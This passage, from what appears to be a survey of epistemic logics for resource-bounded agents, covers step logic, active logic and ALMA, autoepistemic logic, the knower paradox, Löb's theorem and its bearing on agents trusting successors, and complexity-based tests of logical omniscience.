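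But the protection depends partly on what the agent has stored. Suppose it holds B and ¬B, and also the tautology "B implies (¬B implies q)", where q is some unrelated sentence. One step of modus ponens gives "¬B implies q". The agent still has ¬B, because rule 7 does not drop it until a step later, so it derives q. In practice, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis generally gave SL7 no tautologies.

They prove that SL7 is consistent at every step if all the agent's observations are logically valid and none of them mentions Now. For each step, they construct an interpretation of the agent's language in which everything the agent believes at that step is true, and they show that each rule preserves this from one step to the next. The rules therefore don't create contradictions by themselves, but the theorem covers very few agents. It doesn't cover the program in the chain example, since p1 is not logically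 valid, or any agent that learns facts about the world. With no observations, the agent's only belief at step i is Now(i).

For agents that do run into contradictions, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis define a weaker goal. A step logic is self-stabilising if an agent that receives only finitely many observations always becomes consistent again and stays consistent. They conjecture that a "powerful and natural class" of such logics exists. SL7 as given here is not self-stabilising. If an agent stores P, "P implies B", R and "R implies not B", it derives both B and not B again at every step, however often it drops them. To end the conflict, the agent would have to trace the contradiction to its sources and give up one of them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis left this for later work.

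### Results that depend on timing and wording

Which sentences an SL7 agent distrusts depends on the path its reasoning has taken. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis regard this as being in the spirit of real-time reasoning, but the Brother problem shows how much can turn on it. Take the agent that has the axiom and "P implies B" but not P. If someone tells it at step 1 that it has a brother, it keeps that belief for good. If the same news arrives once, at step 2, the rules give a different result:

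1. At step 2 the agent has B from the observation, but it also reports that it did not know B at step 1.
2. At step 3 it concludes ¬B from that report, and at step 4 it records the contradiction.
3. At step 5 it has neither B nor ¬B. It cannot derive B again, because it does not have P.
4. At step 6 it reports that it did not know B at step 5.
5. At step 7 it concludes that it has no brother.

The agent heard the truth directly but lost it within a few steps. B survived in the earlier example only because the agent still had premises from which to derive it.

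The same policy can restore the wrong belief in the chain example. Suppose the agent also observes at step 1 that the tenth domino is still standing, so it has "not p10". It derives p10 at step 10 and records the contradiction at step 11. At step 12 it derives p10 again from p9 and the last conditional, but "not p10" is permanently lost. Someone who had seen the domino standing would do better to doubt one of the conditionals.

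Even the way a belief is phrased can matter. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis consider a logically equivalent version of the axiom:

(∀x)[Now(x) → (¬K(x − 1, B) → ¬B)].

At step 3, the agent derives from this and Now(2) that "¬K(1, B) implies ¬B". The agent inherits that sentence because it refers to a fixed step rather than the present. The agent also keeps ¬K(1, B), which remains true. From then on it concludes ¬B at every step, even if it has since derived B. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this a dangling time parameter and had no general solution in 1990.

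### A semantics for beliefs that only seem consistent

An agent that can hold contradictory beliefs needs a different semantics from Hintikka's. In *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008) offer one for active logic. They start from the idea that inconsistent beliefs seem consistent to an agent until it notices the inconsistency. In their example, Fred believes that John is from the Midwest, that if John is from the Midwest then he is unhappy, and that John is happy, but Fred has never considered these beliefs together.

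Anderson and colleagues represent how things seem to Fred by attaching a number to each occurrence of a sentence letter. All the numbers start at 0. An apperception function may change some of them, and two occurrences with different numbers count as different letters. If "John is happy" gets number 1 inside the conditional and keeps 0 where it stands alone, Fred's three beliefs are consistent, as if he took "happy" in two senses. There is always an apperception function that makes the agent's beliefs about the world consistent, because a function can give every occurrence its own number.

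A set of sentences about the world is a one-step consequence of the agent's beliefs if a single apperception function makes the beliefs consistent and each sentence in the set follows classically from what remains after removing any direct contradictions. Under this definition, a rule that derives any sentence whatever from inconsistent beliefs is unsound. For example, no consistent set of premises implies "not (p implies p)", so no apperception function can produce it.

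An earlier version of the semantics, which reset all the numbers to 0 after every step, failed this test. Anderson and colleagues credit Johan Hovold with the counterexample. An agent believes p, "p implies q" and "not q". In the first step it uses only "not q" and infers "q implies r", which is classically correct. In the second step it ignores "not q" and uses the other sentences to infer q and then r. Since r can be any sentence, the agent can infer anything in two steps. The 2008 version leaves the changed numbers in place.

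But when the agent's beliefs about the world are consistent and all the numbers are 0, Anderson and colleagues prove that a sentence is a one-step consequence exactly when it is a classical consequence. In the chain example, p10 is therefore a one-step consequence of the ten stored sentences, and so is the last letter of a chain with a million links. Anderson and colleagues say that the delay in such cases comes from the agent's rules. An agent with only ordinary modus ponens needs nine steps, while an agent with a rule that covers several links at once needs fewer, and both rules are sound under the semantics.

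They call an agent that infers every one-step consequence at once an ideal active logic agent. Such an agent is logically omniscient about the world whenever its beliefs are consistent. It could in principle find the consequences with truth tables, but they concede that this is impractical, and a practical agent infers only some of them. Classical consequence is the only limit the semantics places on what an agent may conclude about the world in one step. The semantics enforces the passage of time only for the agent's beliefs about itself. For example, an agent with Now(3) can reach Now(8) only after five steps, whichever rules it has.

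### ALMA, a cephalopod and a birthday cake

The Maryland group has implemented active logic in a program called the active logic machine, or ALMA. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests treating one step as about a tenth of a second, roughly the time people need for an elementary mental task. At that rate, the agent would derive p10 nine-tenths of a second after receiving its premises.

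A 2022 doctoral dissertation by Matthew Goldberg describes ALMA 2.0, which can put sentences in quotation marks and so reason about them in more detail. *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, by Goldberg and Perlis, tests it on rules with exceptions. ALMA believes that mollusks have shells, and that cephalopods are mollusks without shells. It then observes that Steve is a cephalopod. One step later it infers that Steve is a mollusk and has no shell, and after another step it infers that he has a shell.

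ALMA handles this contradiction better than SL7 would. It traces the two conclusions to the sentences they came from and finds that one rule concerns a narrower category than the other. It then weakens the broader rule to "mollusks have shells unless known to be abnormal in this respect" and restores the belief that Steve has no shell. Its answers change in the meantime. When asked about its beliefs at step 3, it does not claim that Steve has a shell, because it distrusts that sentence after the contradiction. For step 5 it answers both yes and no, because it has derived both conclusions again, and by step 8 it answers only no.

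Goldberg and Perlis defend such changes of mind. The usual approaches to rules with exceptions check whether a conclusion is consistent with everything the agent believes, which in general no program can decide. ALMA checks only whether it currently has a sentence that counts against the conclusion, so it may act on an answer that it is about to withdraw. It also needs axioms that specify which of two conflicting rules should win. In the cephalopod example, the rule for the narrower category wins, but Goldberg and Perlis acknowledge in their conclusion that their method does not extend to overlapping categories when neither contains the other.

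They also give ALMA a separate store of beliefs for each agent it knows about, and run the inference rules inside each store. This resembles Konolige's attachment, except that the simulation takes time. In one test, ALMA tells Bob that it will give Carol a cake, and all three know that Carol is close enough to hear. ALMA concludes at step 8 that the cake will not surprise Carol, at step 12 that Carol believes this too, and at step 14 that Bob believes that Carol believes it.

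### Growing belief sets

Every report of past ignorance stays true, so the SL7 agent inherits all of them. In the chain example, the agent adds nine reports at step 2, saying that it did not know p2 to p10 at step 1. It adds eight more at step 3, about p3 to p10, and one fewer at each later step. By the time it derives p10, it has at least 45 reports about the letters alone. The program with room for fifteen sentences, which reached p6 using only modus ponens, would run out of room at step 2 under the rules of SL7.

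A larger belief set also makes each step slower, because a step lasts as long as the agent takes to apply every rule to all its beliefs. Anderson and colleagues note that even the simple search for a missing sentence takes longer as the belief set grows. If the agent's clock advances by one at each step while the steps get longer in real time, the agent can no longer use the clock to judge how close the train is. At the time of their paper, ALMA moved beliefs older than some arbitrary age into a searchable log file. This keeps the active set small, but the next inference may need one of the old beliefs as a premise.

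Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe an earlier program with a more selective memory. Its short-term memory usually holds eight sentences, and when a new one comes in, the oldest moves to a store of past thoughts. A long-term memory supplies further sentences by association. In their example, the thought that Tweety is a bird brings up the rule that birds fly. One cycle later the program infers that Tweety flies, which brings up the rule that flying things have wings. Eight was the smallest size that worked well on tasks in several domains, and larger sizes worked no better.

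If this program held the nine conditionals in long-term memory, each associated with its first letter, it would need two cycles per link, one to recall the conditional and one to apply it. It would reach p10 after eighteen cycles, twice as many as the SL7 agent needs, but it would never have to keep all ten sentences in mind at once. This works because each letter brings up the right conditional. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that with a very large long-term memory, a single thought could bring up many associations together, and that they still needed a robust way to keep out the irrelevant ones.

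### Which conclusion comes first

An SL7 agent draws every conclusion that is one step away, useful or not. The advantage is that no inference has to wait for another, so p10 still appears at step 10 even if the ten sentences of the chain example arrive with a thousand unrelated ones. But the agent also makes all the unrelated inferences, and no rule gives priority to conclusions that bear on a deadline. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis designed their logic with the Nell and Dudley problem in mind, but did not offer a solution to it in 1990. Madhura Nirkhe later wrote a doctoral thesis at Maryland on planning that accounts for the time planning takes.

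Brody and Perlis, in *Diasynchronic Logic*, instead let the agent draw only one conclusion at a time. A buffer holds potential inferences, and a preference rule selects the next one. A faster underlying process can change a thought while the agent is forming it. For example, an agent counting people as they enter a room may decide that the count is taking too long and settle for "at least 11", which is enough to conclude that the room is over capacity.

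Brody and Perlis hope to avoid the combinatorial explosion of inferences in this way, but the preference rule then determines which conclusions the agent reaches and how soon. In the chain example, an agent with a good rule picks p2, then p3 and so on, and has p10 after nine choices. Each irrelevant choice delays p10 by one turn, and if the rule always ranks something else higher, the agent never derives it. Brody and Perlis acknowledge that a badly chosen mechanism could make the logic incomplete. They suggest that the agent should prefer conclusions that are true, efficient to reach and effective, but they do not say how it should estimate these qualities before drawing the conclusion. They had not yet implemented the design.

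## When an agent's logic speaks about its own beliefs: introspection and self-reference

An SL7 agent finds out one step late what it does not know, and may have to retract what it concludes in the meantime. Robert Moore, who posed the Brother problem, did not model the steps of reasoning. His autoepistemic logic, set out in full in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore 1985), describes what an ideally rational agent would believe once it had finished reflecting on its own beliefs.

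### Stable expansions

The language is propositional logic with one extra symbol, L, where LP means "I believe P". Let T be the set of everything the agent believes. Following a suggestion of Stalnaker's, Moore calls T stable if it meets three conditions:

- T contains every logical consequence of its members;
- if P is in T, then LP is in T;
- if P is not in T, then ¬LP is in T.

A stable set may still contain beliefs that the agent has no reason to hold. Moore therefore adds that everything in T must follow from the agent's premises, A, together with correct reports of what it does and does not believe. A set that meets all these requirements is a stable expansion of A. If Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, the definition is

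T = Cn(A ∪ {LP : P ∈ T} ∪ {¬LP : P ∉ T}).

Because T appears on both sides, nobody can build it by starting from A and applying rules. One has to guess which sentences are in T and then check the guess. Moore's example has two premises, "if I don't believe P, then Q" and "if I don't believe Q, then P", or ¬LP → Q and ¬LQ → P. There are four guesses to check:

| Guess about T | Reports this adds | What follows from premises and reports | Is the guess right? |
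|---|---|---|---|
| Q but not P | LQ, ¬LP | Q but not P | yes |
| P but not Q | LP, ¬LQ | P but not Q | yes |
| neither | ¬LP, ¬LQ | both | no |
| both | LP, LQ | neither | no |

The premises therefore have two stable expansions. In the expansion with Q, the beliefs that don't mention L are exactly the consequences of Q. Moore proves that such beliefs determine all the others, which here include LQ, LLQ, ¬LP and L¬LP. Other premises have no stable expansion. For example, if the only premise is ¬LP → P, the agent has grounds for P only while it does not believe P.

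In the Brother problem, the premise is B → LB, "if I had a brother, I would believe it". Its only stable expansion contains ¬B. If the agent also has the premises P and "P implies B", the only stable expansion contains B. The SL7 agent, given similar premises, believed for a while that it had no brother because it checked for B before deriving it. Moore's agent avoids this error because it already has every consequence of its premises when it checks.

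Introspection is thus added to logical omniscience, which the first condition builds in. In the chain example, the stable expansion of the ten stored sentences contains p10, Lp10, LLp10 and so on without end. For every sentence P the agent does not believe, it also contains the true sentence ¬LP. Moore shows that every consistent stable set can be described by a set of possible worlds, as in Hintikka's logic, with LP true in each world exactly when P is true in all of them.

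Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, notes that omniscience becomes a problem in stable expansions, and expects Moore to dismiss it because ideal agents have no resource limits. Moore says that his logic assumes unlimited time and memory and is not a plausible model of any finite agent, but he regards it as the model that rational agents should approach as their resources grow. This is difficult to apply to his own two-premise example, because an agent with more time and memory would still have no reason to approach one expansion rather than the other. The reports of ignorance also take a lot of computation, for the same reason as in Kubono and Tojo's logic. Reichgelt observes that a proof method that lists all the members of T is infeasible at best, and impossible if the underlying logic is undecidable.

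Moore's agent also believes, for every sentence P, that if it believes P, then P is true. If P is in T, then LP → P follows from P, and if P is not in T, it follows from ¬LP. Deriving LP → P in this way is harmless, but assuming it as a premise is not. Moore warns that an agent "who assumes that he is infallible is liable to believe anything". If the agent's only premise is LP → P, one of its stable expansions contains P, supported only by the agent's belief in it, because if P is in T, so is LP, and LP and the premise together yield P.

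### Operators and predicates

Moore's L is an operator, which attaches to a sentence to form a longer sentence. Belief can also be expressed as a predicate, which attaches to a name. "Alice believes 'snow is white'" then has the same form as "Alice admires Bob", with the name of a sentence in place of the name of a person. In arithmetic, a logician can name sentences by assigning each one a code number. The name of A is written ⌜A⌝, so K⌜A⌝ means that the agent knows A.

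Predicates have the advantage that a variable can replace a name. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, gives the example of an agent that believes it knows everything another agent knows. With a predicate, this belief is about all x such that K₂(x), and no sentence in a standard operator language expresses it. Reichgelt describes a practical use. A program that stores the knowledge of several experts may need the instruction to believe, on certain problems, everything that one of them believes. For an agent that thinks about itself, the most important example comes from Perlis, in *Languages with Self Reference II*. An intelligent reasoner should be able to tell itself that it has some false belief, which takes a variable:

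∃x (Bel(x) ∧ ¬True(x)).

### The paradox of the knower

In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague discovered that a knowledge predicate can lead to contradiction. They were studying the surprise examination, in which a teacher promises pupils a test on a day when they will not expect it. According to Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, their paradox of the knower is a purified form of that puzzle, and Montague later used it against treating necessity and similar notions as predicates. In the version that Bolander reports, it has four assumptions, which apply to all sentences A and B:

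| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Truth | If the agent knows A, then A: K⌜A⌝ → A |
| Known truth | The agent knows each instance of Truth: K⌜K⌜A⌝ → A⌝ |
| Known implication | If the agent knows A and knows "A implies B", it knows B |
| Arithmetic | The agent knows every theorem of arithmetic |

The other ingredient is self-reference. By a standard construction, the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G for which arithmetic proves

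G ↔ ¬K⌜G⌝.

So G amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence". The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent knows G. By Truth, G holds, and by the construction of G, the agent does not know G. The supposition contradicts itself, so the agent does not know G. By the construction again, G is true.
2. Apart from arithmetic and logic, step 1 relied only on K⌜G⌝ → G. Arithmetic therefore proves (K⌜G⌝ → G) → G, and by the Arithmetic assumption the agent knows this.
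3. By Known truth, the agent knows K⌜G⌝ → G.
4. By Known implication, the agent knows G, which contradicts step 1.

The result requires very little arithmetic. *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* (2014) states it for any theory that extends Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of the whole numbers without mathematical induction.

*The knower paradox and epistemic closure* (1998) holds that the paradox refutes even the most widely accepted closure principles. Bounded agents' knowledge is not closed under implication anyway, but running out of time on long proofs would not be enough to escape the paradox. The argument uses Known implication only once, at step 4, on two short sentences, so an agent would have to miss that particular application of modus ponens.

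Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that belief, which may be false, has the same difficulty. His version replaces Truth with two assumptions: introspection (an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A) and consistency (it never believes a contradiction). Steps 2 to 4 don't assume that the agent's beliefs are true, so they still show that it believes G. By introspection, it believes that it believes G. But it also believes that G is equivalent to "I do not believe G", so it believes that it does not believe G, which violates consistency.

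Moore's ideal agent meets nearly all of Thomason's assumptions. Its beliefs are closed under logical consequence, it knows what it believes, and it is confident that each of its beliefs is true. If it also knew arithmetic and its L were a predicate, its beliefs would be inconsistent. Moore avoids this inconsistency because his language has no sentence like G, and he notes that this is a characteristic difference between operators and predicates.

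Another option is to reject the principle that we believe our own beliefs to be true. Moore summarises a proposal by his colleague David Israel that does this. Israel appeals to the paradox of the preface, in which an author stands by every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some are surely wrong. He would require only that an agent that believes P does not also believe that it doesn't believe P. Agents would not have to know everything about their own beliefs. This suits bounded agents better, because they can meet the requirement by having no belief about whether they believe P.

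### A restriction that keeps the predicate

The paradox has led many logicians to return to operators. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, argues that this is not enough by itself. Perlis contends that any reasonable language for common-sense reasoning needs self-reference and the ability to substitute one expression into another. He doubts that the operator approach keeps its apparent advantage in such a language. Operators are safe in Moore's logic because its language is not expressive enough to construct G.

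*The Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* (des Rivières and Levesque, 1986) proposes a repair that keeps the predicate but applies the assumptions only to sentences that Bolander calls regular. A formula is regular if K occurs in it only in front of the name of a specific regular formula, never directly in front of a variable. "There is a number that the agent knows to be Mike's telephone number" is regular, because K applies to the name of the formula "Mike's telephone number is x". "The system utters only what it believes" is not regular, because its belief predicate applies to a variable that ranges over sentences.

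With this restriction, the four assumptions about knowledge are consistent with arithmetic, and so are Thomason's assumptions about belief. Bolander's proof helps explain why. To find out whether K⌜A⌝ is true, one can check whether A is true, then check the parts of A, and so on. In a regular sentence, each step from K⌜A⌝ to A removes one layer of K, so the search must end at sentences without K, whose truth values are already settled. With G, the search would go back and forth between G and K⌜G⌝ forever. G remains in the language, but the restricted assumptions do not apply to it because it is not regular.

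However, the assumptions no longer cover the general statements that made predicates attractive, such as Perlis's "I have a false belief." In 1998, Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered some of them by allowing variables that range over a limited class of sentences, such as the regular ones. A user can then believe that the system believes every sentence it utters from that class. Bolander extends the permitted set slightly. An agent can thus reason about all its beliefs of a certain kind, but the modeller has to specify that kind in advance.

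### Löb's theorem

The knower paradox concerns assumptions that a modeller makes about an agent. Suppose instead that the agent's beliefs are simply the theorems of its internal logic, S, and that S is strong enough for arithmetic. The program with the ten sentences has no use for arithmetic, but an agent that reasons about programs, including its own, does. Because proofs are finite lists of symbols, arithmetic can describe them. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "S proves A". For the usual systems, the following are then theorems about S, which nobody has to assume:

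- if S proves A, then S proves □A;
- S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- S proves □A → □□A.

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if S proves □A → A, then S proves A. His proof also uses self-reference. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence C that S proves equivalent to □C → A, so C amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then A".

1. S proves C → (□C → A), by the construction of C.
2. S can therefore prove □C → (□□C → □A), by the first two facts about □.
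3. S also proves □C → □□C, by the third fact, and so it proves □C → □A.
4. By hypothesis, S proves □A → A. Together with step 3, this gives □C → A.
5. But □C → A is equivalent to C, so S proves C, and by the first fact it proves □C.
6. From □C and □C → A, S proves A.

To prove that whatever it proves is true, the agent would have to prove □A → A for every sentence A, including the false sentence "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, if it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it also proves 0 = 1, and its logic is inconsistent. A consistent agent of this kind therefore cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, even if all its theorems are true. A modeller using a stronger logic may be able to prove that they are.

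This shows how a real theorem-prover avoids the knower paradox. If its logic is consistent, it satisfies all of Thomason's assumptions except Known truth. It proves □A → A only when it already proves A, so the implication adds nothing. Moore's agent, by contrast, believed LP → P for every P. When it did not believe P, it derived the implication from ¬LP, its belief that it did not believe P. A consistent theorem-prover cannot prove such statements about itself. According to *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981), if knowledge is closed under proof, then a proof that one does not know something also yields a proof of consistency. An inconsistent logic proves everything, so an agent that proves ¬□A for any sentence A has proved that its logic is consistent. By the argument about 0 = 1, a consistent agent cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove of any sentence that it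 will never prove it.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a practical difficulty for agents that modify themselves or build other agents. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule. It must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

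From the successor's design, the agent proves that if the successor takes action b, then S proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, the agent also needs to prove that if S proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, S proves this conditional only for those actions that S already proves safe. If the agent could prove it for all actions at once, then S would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can still check the successor's actions one at a time by finding the proofs itself, but the successor was supposed to save it that work. The same difficulty arises when an agent has to rely today on proofs that it will only find tomorrow.

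One reply is to give the agent a stronger logic, S⁺, made up of S plus the axiom □A → A for every sentence A. If S is sound, so is S⁺. The agent can now prove that a successor using S will act safely. But the successor has only S, so it can't justify building its own successor that also uses S. To provide for a hundred generations, the agent needs a hundred such additions, and each generation has a weaker logic than its parent.

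To avoid the decline, one could give both agents S⁺ but let them act only on proofs in S, and use the extra axiom just to endorse other agents' reasoning. This works until the successor must decide whether to build a third agent, which is itself an action. If the successor may use only S for this decision, it can't show that the third agent is safe. If it may use S⁺, the original agent has to trust conclusions drawn in S⁺, its own logic, and Löb's theorem applies again with S⁺ in place of S. Replacing proof with degrees of belief changes the problem. Logical induction, a method from 2016, lets an agent place a form of trust in its own later credences.

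### Knowing one's own limits

Löb's theorem depends on arithmetic, but standard epistemic models limit self-knowledge even without arithmetic. S4 and S5 agents both know only truths, and both know what they know. An S5 agent also knows what it doesn't know, but an agent of the weaker type S4 may not, which seems more realistic for a person. Liu (2019), in *Two Tales of Epistemic Models*, argues that an agent that fits S4 but not S5 cannot know this about itself.

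His example has two worlds. In w₁, where p is true, the agent considers both worlds possible. In w₂, where p is false, she considers only w₂ possible. Suppose she is in w₁. By Hintikka's clause, she does not know p, because p is false in w₂. If she then learns the model itself, she can reason that she considers two worlds possible, that she would do this only in w₁, and that she must therefore be in w₁. She now knows p, although she has received no evidence about p and has only reflected on her own state.

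Liu also tells the story with two people. Ann does not know p, and does not know that she does not know it. Bill, who knows what type of agent she is, asks whether she knows p. Ann must be as informative as she can but may assert only what she knows, so she can't answer either yes or no. Bill infers from her silence that she does not know p, since if she did, she would know that she did and would say yes. But Ann could ask herself the same question. If she knows that she is an S4 agent, she can draw Bill's conclusion and come to know that she doesn't know p. Once she can do this in every such case, she is an S5 agent.

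The model is thus accurate only as long as Ann doesn't have it. Liu concludes that the agent's point of view and the theorist's are asymmetric, and that many cognitive shortcomings seem impossible to represent in these models from the agent's side. Another of his examples is a blindspot, a world that the agent never considers possible, even when it is the actual one. A theorist can put it into the model, but the agent cannot consistently believe "this is the world I'm in, and I have ruled it out". S5 agents do not face the puzzle about Ann, but Liu doubts that finite beings could acquire the complete description of themselves that economists' models of such agents assume.

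Liu's two-world example looks less puzzling for agents with an internal logic, which he does not discuss. In w₂ the agent would know that p is false, so her knowledge of the model includes the premise "if p were false, I would know it". She notices that she does not know that p is false and concludes p, as in the Brother problem. This inference is paradoxical in a possible-worlds model because the agent has every conclusion from the outset, so she never has the premise without p. An SL7 agent can have the premise at one step, report at the next that it did not know "not p", and conclude p a step later, without making the report false.

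Such an agent can therefore know some of its own limits without being ideal. In the chain example, it reports that it did not yet know p10. Reports about its future beliefs are harder. The program with the ten sentences and modus ponens could work out that it will never derive "p1 or q", because modus ponens cannot produce it from the stored sentences. But if an agent's beliefs are the theorems of a consistent logic with arithmetic, it cannot prove, for any sentence, that it will never derive that sentence.

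## Charging for inference: complexity tests and logics with a reasoning budget, from 1994

A bounded agent usually needs to know whether it can derive a sentence before it has to act, rather than whether it will ever derive it. With step logic, one can find this out for a particular agent by running its rules and counting the steps. From the mid-1990s, logicians looked for more general ways to build the resources needed for inference into a logic of knowledge, measuring them in seconds, steps, memory or proof length.

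In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge, one of the approaches Halpern and Pucella compare. An agent knows a statement if its algorithm returns yes for that statement. The algorithm can include a time limit. In the chain example, an algorithm that applies modus ponens for nine seconds and then checks memory for p10 returns yes, but it returns no if it stops after five seconds.

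This is correct for both programs, but Artemov and Kuznets point out in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014) that the algorithms usually remain unspecified. A modeller can allow only fast ones, but no sentence of the logic expresses that restriction. They compare noughts and crosses with chess. In both games, the rules settle whether a given strategy can lose. Many adults know a strategy for noughts and crosses that never loses, but nobody has found one for chess. An awareness set can record this difference by including one strategy and leaving out the other, but it does not explain why chess is harder. Artemov and Kuznets want to explain this by the amount of work involved.

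### Knowing within a given time

In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Ho Ngoc Duc of Leipzig (usually cited in later papers as Duc) adds time to the knowledge operator to avoid having to choose between omniscient agents and ignorant ones. Logics of explicit belief avoid omniscience by weakening the agent's powers of inference, and some weaken them so far that they also describe "complete idiots", who cannot draw the simplest conclusion. Designers who want intelligent artificial agents therefore go back to omniscient models and hope that the difference from real agents will not matter. Ho accepts this for small problems, but not for a salesman who needs the shortest route through many towns or a chess player who must move soon.

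His first logics added an operator ⟨F⟩, where ⟨F⟩A means that A is true after some course of reasoning by the agent. An agent that knows A and knows "A implies B" need not know B, but it can come to know B by reasoning. These logics had no measure of how much reasoning the agent needs to reach B, and they could not describe agents that reason about their own knowledge or each other's.

The later logic replaces ⟨F⟩ with a time limit. Kˣφ, read as "the agent knows φ within x units of time", means that if someone asks the agent about φ, it can reliably answer yes within x units. "Reliably" means that the agent must be able to choose a method that works, and merely having one isn't enough. The method need not be a proof, since the agent may look the answer up or ask an expert. Kˣφ doesn't predict that the agent will know φ after x units, because it may never work φ out if nobody asks.

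Besides propositional logic and the arithmetic of addition, the basic system has three principles:

- if ∃xKˣφ and ∃yKʸ(φ → ψ), then ∃zKᶻψ;
- if Kˣφ, then Kʸφ for any larger number y;
- if φ is a theorem, so is ∃xKˣφ.

An agent knows φ explicitly, written K⁰φ, when it can answer φ with no further reasoning. In the chain example, K⁰ holds for each of the ten stored sentences, and nine uses of the first principle give ∃xKˣp10. The agent may still lack K⁰p2, and the logic even allows an agent with no explicit knowledge. So an agent in this logic can be slow but still able to reason. But ∃xKˣp10 means only that some amount of time is enough, so it doesn't settle whether the agent can answer by a given deadline.

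To estimate the amount, Ho turns to complexity theory. Suppose the stored sentences have total length m, the query has length l, and the query follows from the stored sentences by propositional logic. An agent can confirm this by going through the combinations of truth values that make the query false and checking that each of them also makes some stored sentence false. He gives the time needed as

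t = c · P(m) · 2ˡ,

where P is a polynomial and c depends on the agent's speed.

The factor 2ˡ is too small because its exponent omits letters that appear only in the stored sentences. In the chain example, the query p10 contains one letter, but the stored sentences contain nine others, and 512 combinations of truth values make p10 false. Including those letters in the exponent makes the formula an upper limit, although it is far above the nine steps that modus ponens needs in this example.

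Ho also wants agents to use such estimates about each other. Suppose the query follows from what Bob has stored, and Alice knows what he has stored. Ho's principle then implies that she can quickly come to know that Bob can derive the query by time t. Ho argues that she only has to calculate how hard the query is, not derive it herself. But from that calculation she learns when Bob will have an answer, not whether it will be yes. If she could quickly learn that Bob can derive p10, she would know that p10 follows from the ten sentences without following the chain. The same would be true of a chain with a million links, so reasoning about Bob would make her logically omniscient again.

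Estimates of the minimum time a problem takes are useful too. The timed logic can state that within a year an eavesdropper will not know the factors that would unlock an encrypted message, whereas Hintikka's logic could not express that the message is safe. Ho suggests justifying such statements by proving a minimum time for the problem, although nobody has yet proved a useful one for factoring.

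### A test based on the length of proofs

Artemov and Kuznets use complexity theory to test whether a logic makes its agents omniscient. They identify an agent with the system of rules it reasons by. Among the sentences of the system are knowledge assertions, each of which says of some sentence F that the agent knows F. The test has a weak and a strong version:

- A system passes the weak test if there is a polynomial P such that, for every knowledge assertion A that is a theorem, the sentence F that A is about has a proof of size at most P(|A|), where |A| is the size of A.
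- It passes the strong test if there is an algorithm that turns every such A into a proof of F, in time polynomial in |A|.

A system that fails is omniscient in their sense, because it credits the agent with knowing sentences that the agent could not feasibly prove. The strong test is harder to pass, because even a short proof may be difficult to find.

They measure the proof against the whole assertion A rather than against F, because stating F may not help anyone know it. Fermat's Last Theorem is short, and for centuries stating it brought nobody closer to a proof. By contrast, the proof of the Four Colour Theorem written in the program Coq is an expression from which another computer can restore and check the whole argument, so someone who claims to know the theorem and provides this expression has supplied what is needed to know it.

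Standard epistemic logics fail both tests if NP and co-NP are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. (NP contains the problems where every yes answer has a short, easily checked certificate, and co-NP contains those where every no answer has one.) In these logics, the agent knows every theorem, and "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. To pass the weak test, such a logic would therefore need a proof of every theorem that is at most polynomially longer than the theorem. The theorems include all propositional tautologies, and if every tautology had such a short proof, NP would equal co-NP. Passing the strong test would also require finding the proofs quickly, which would imply that P = NP.

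Weakening the rule that the agent knows every theorem, the apparent source of the problem, does not help. When Artemov and Kuznets restrict the rule to axioms in the standard logic S4, the agent still comes to know every theorem by applying modus ponens. The theorems are unchanged, and their proofs are no shorter. Ho's first logics fail for a similar reason, since "After some reasoning, the agent knows F" is only a few symbols longer than F, however much reasoning it takes.

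The first system that passes a test counts steps. It replaces the single knowledge operator with infinitely many, K₁, K₂ and so on, where KₙA means that the agent can learn A in n steps. The agent can learn any axiom in one step. If it can learn "A implies B" in n steps and A in m steps, it can learn B in n + m + 1 steps. Suppose the agent can learn each of the ten sentences of the chain example in one step. Then it can learn p2 in three steps, p3 in five and p10 in nineteen. The proof of p10 also has nineteen sentences, made up of ten premises and nine conclusions.

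In this system, the size of KₙA is the size of A plus n. Whenever KₙA is a theorem, A has a proof whose number of sentences is at most a fixed multiple of n, so the system passes the weak test when proofs are measured in sentences. This result depends on how n contributes to the size of KₙA. A million has only seven digits, so if n were counted by its decimal digits, a very short assertion could have a proof that ran to a million sentences. Artemov and Kuznets avoid this by counting n at its full value, as if it were written as n strokes.

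The next system replaces the number, which does not show how the steps fit together, with an expression that does. For example, (a · b) means "apply modus ponens to the results of a and b". Once the expression also includes the axioms the proof starts from, a program can rebuild the proof mechanically, and the system passes the strong test. The system is a fragment of justification logic, which replaces "the agent knows F" with a statement such as "t is a justification for F". Justification logic passes the test and ordinary modal logic fails it because t grows with the proof, while the modal operator is always one symbol.

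If these systems were extended to arithmetic, the factors of 2^67 − 1 would illustrate the difference between the tests. There is a short proof that the number has two factors, consisting of the factors and one long multiplication. So "one can learn this in n steps" was already true in 1902 for a suitable n, but knowing n would not have helped Cole find the factors. A justification would have contained the factors, so nobody could have written it down before he finished his search.

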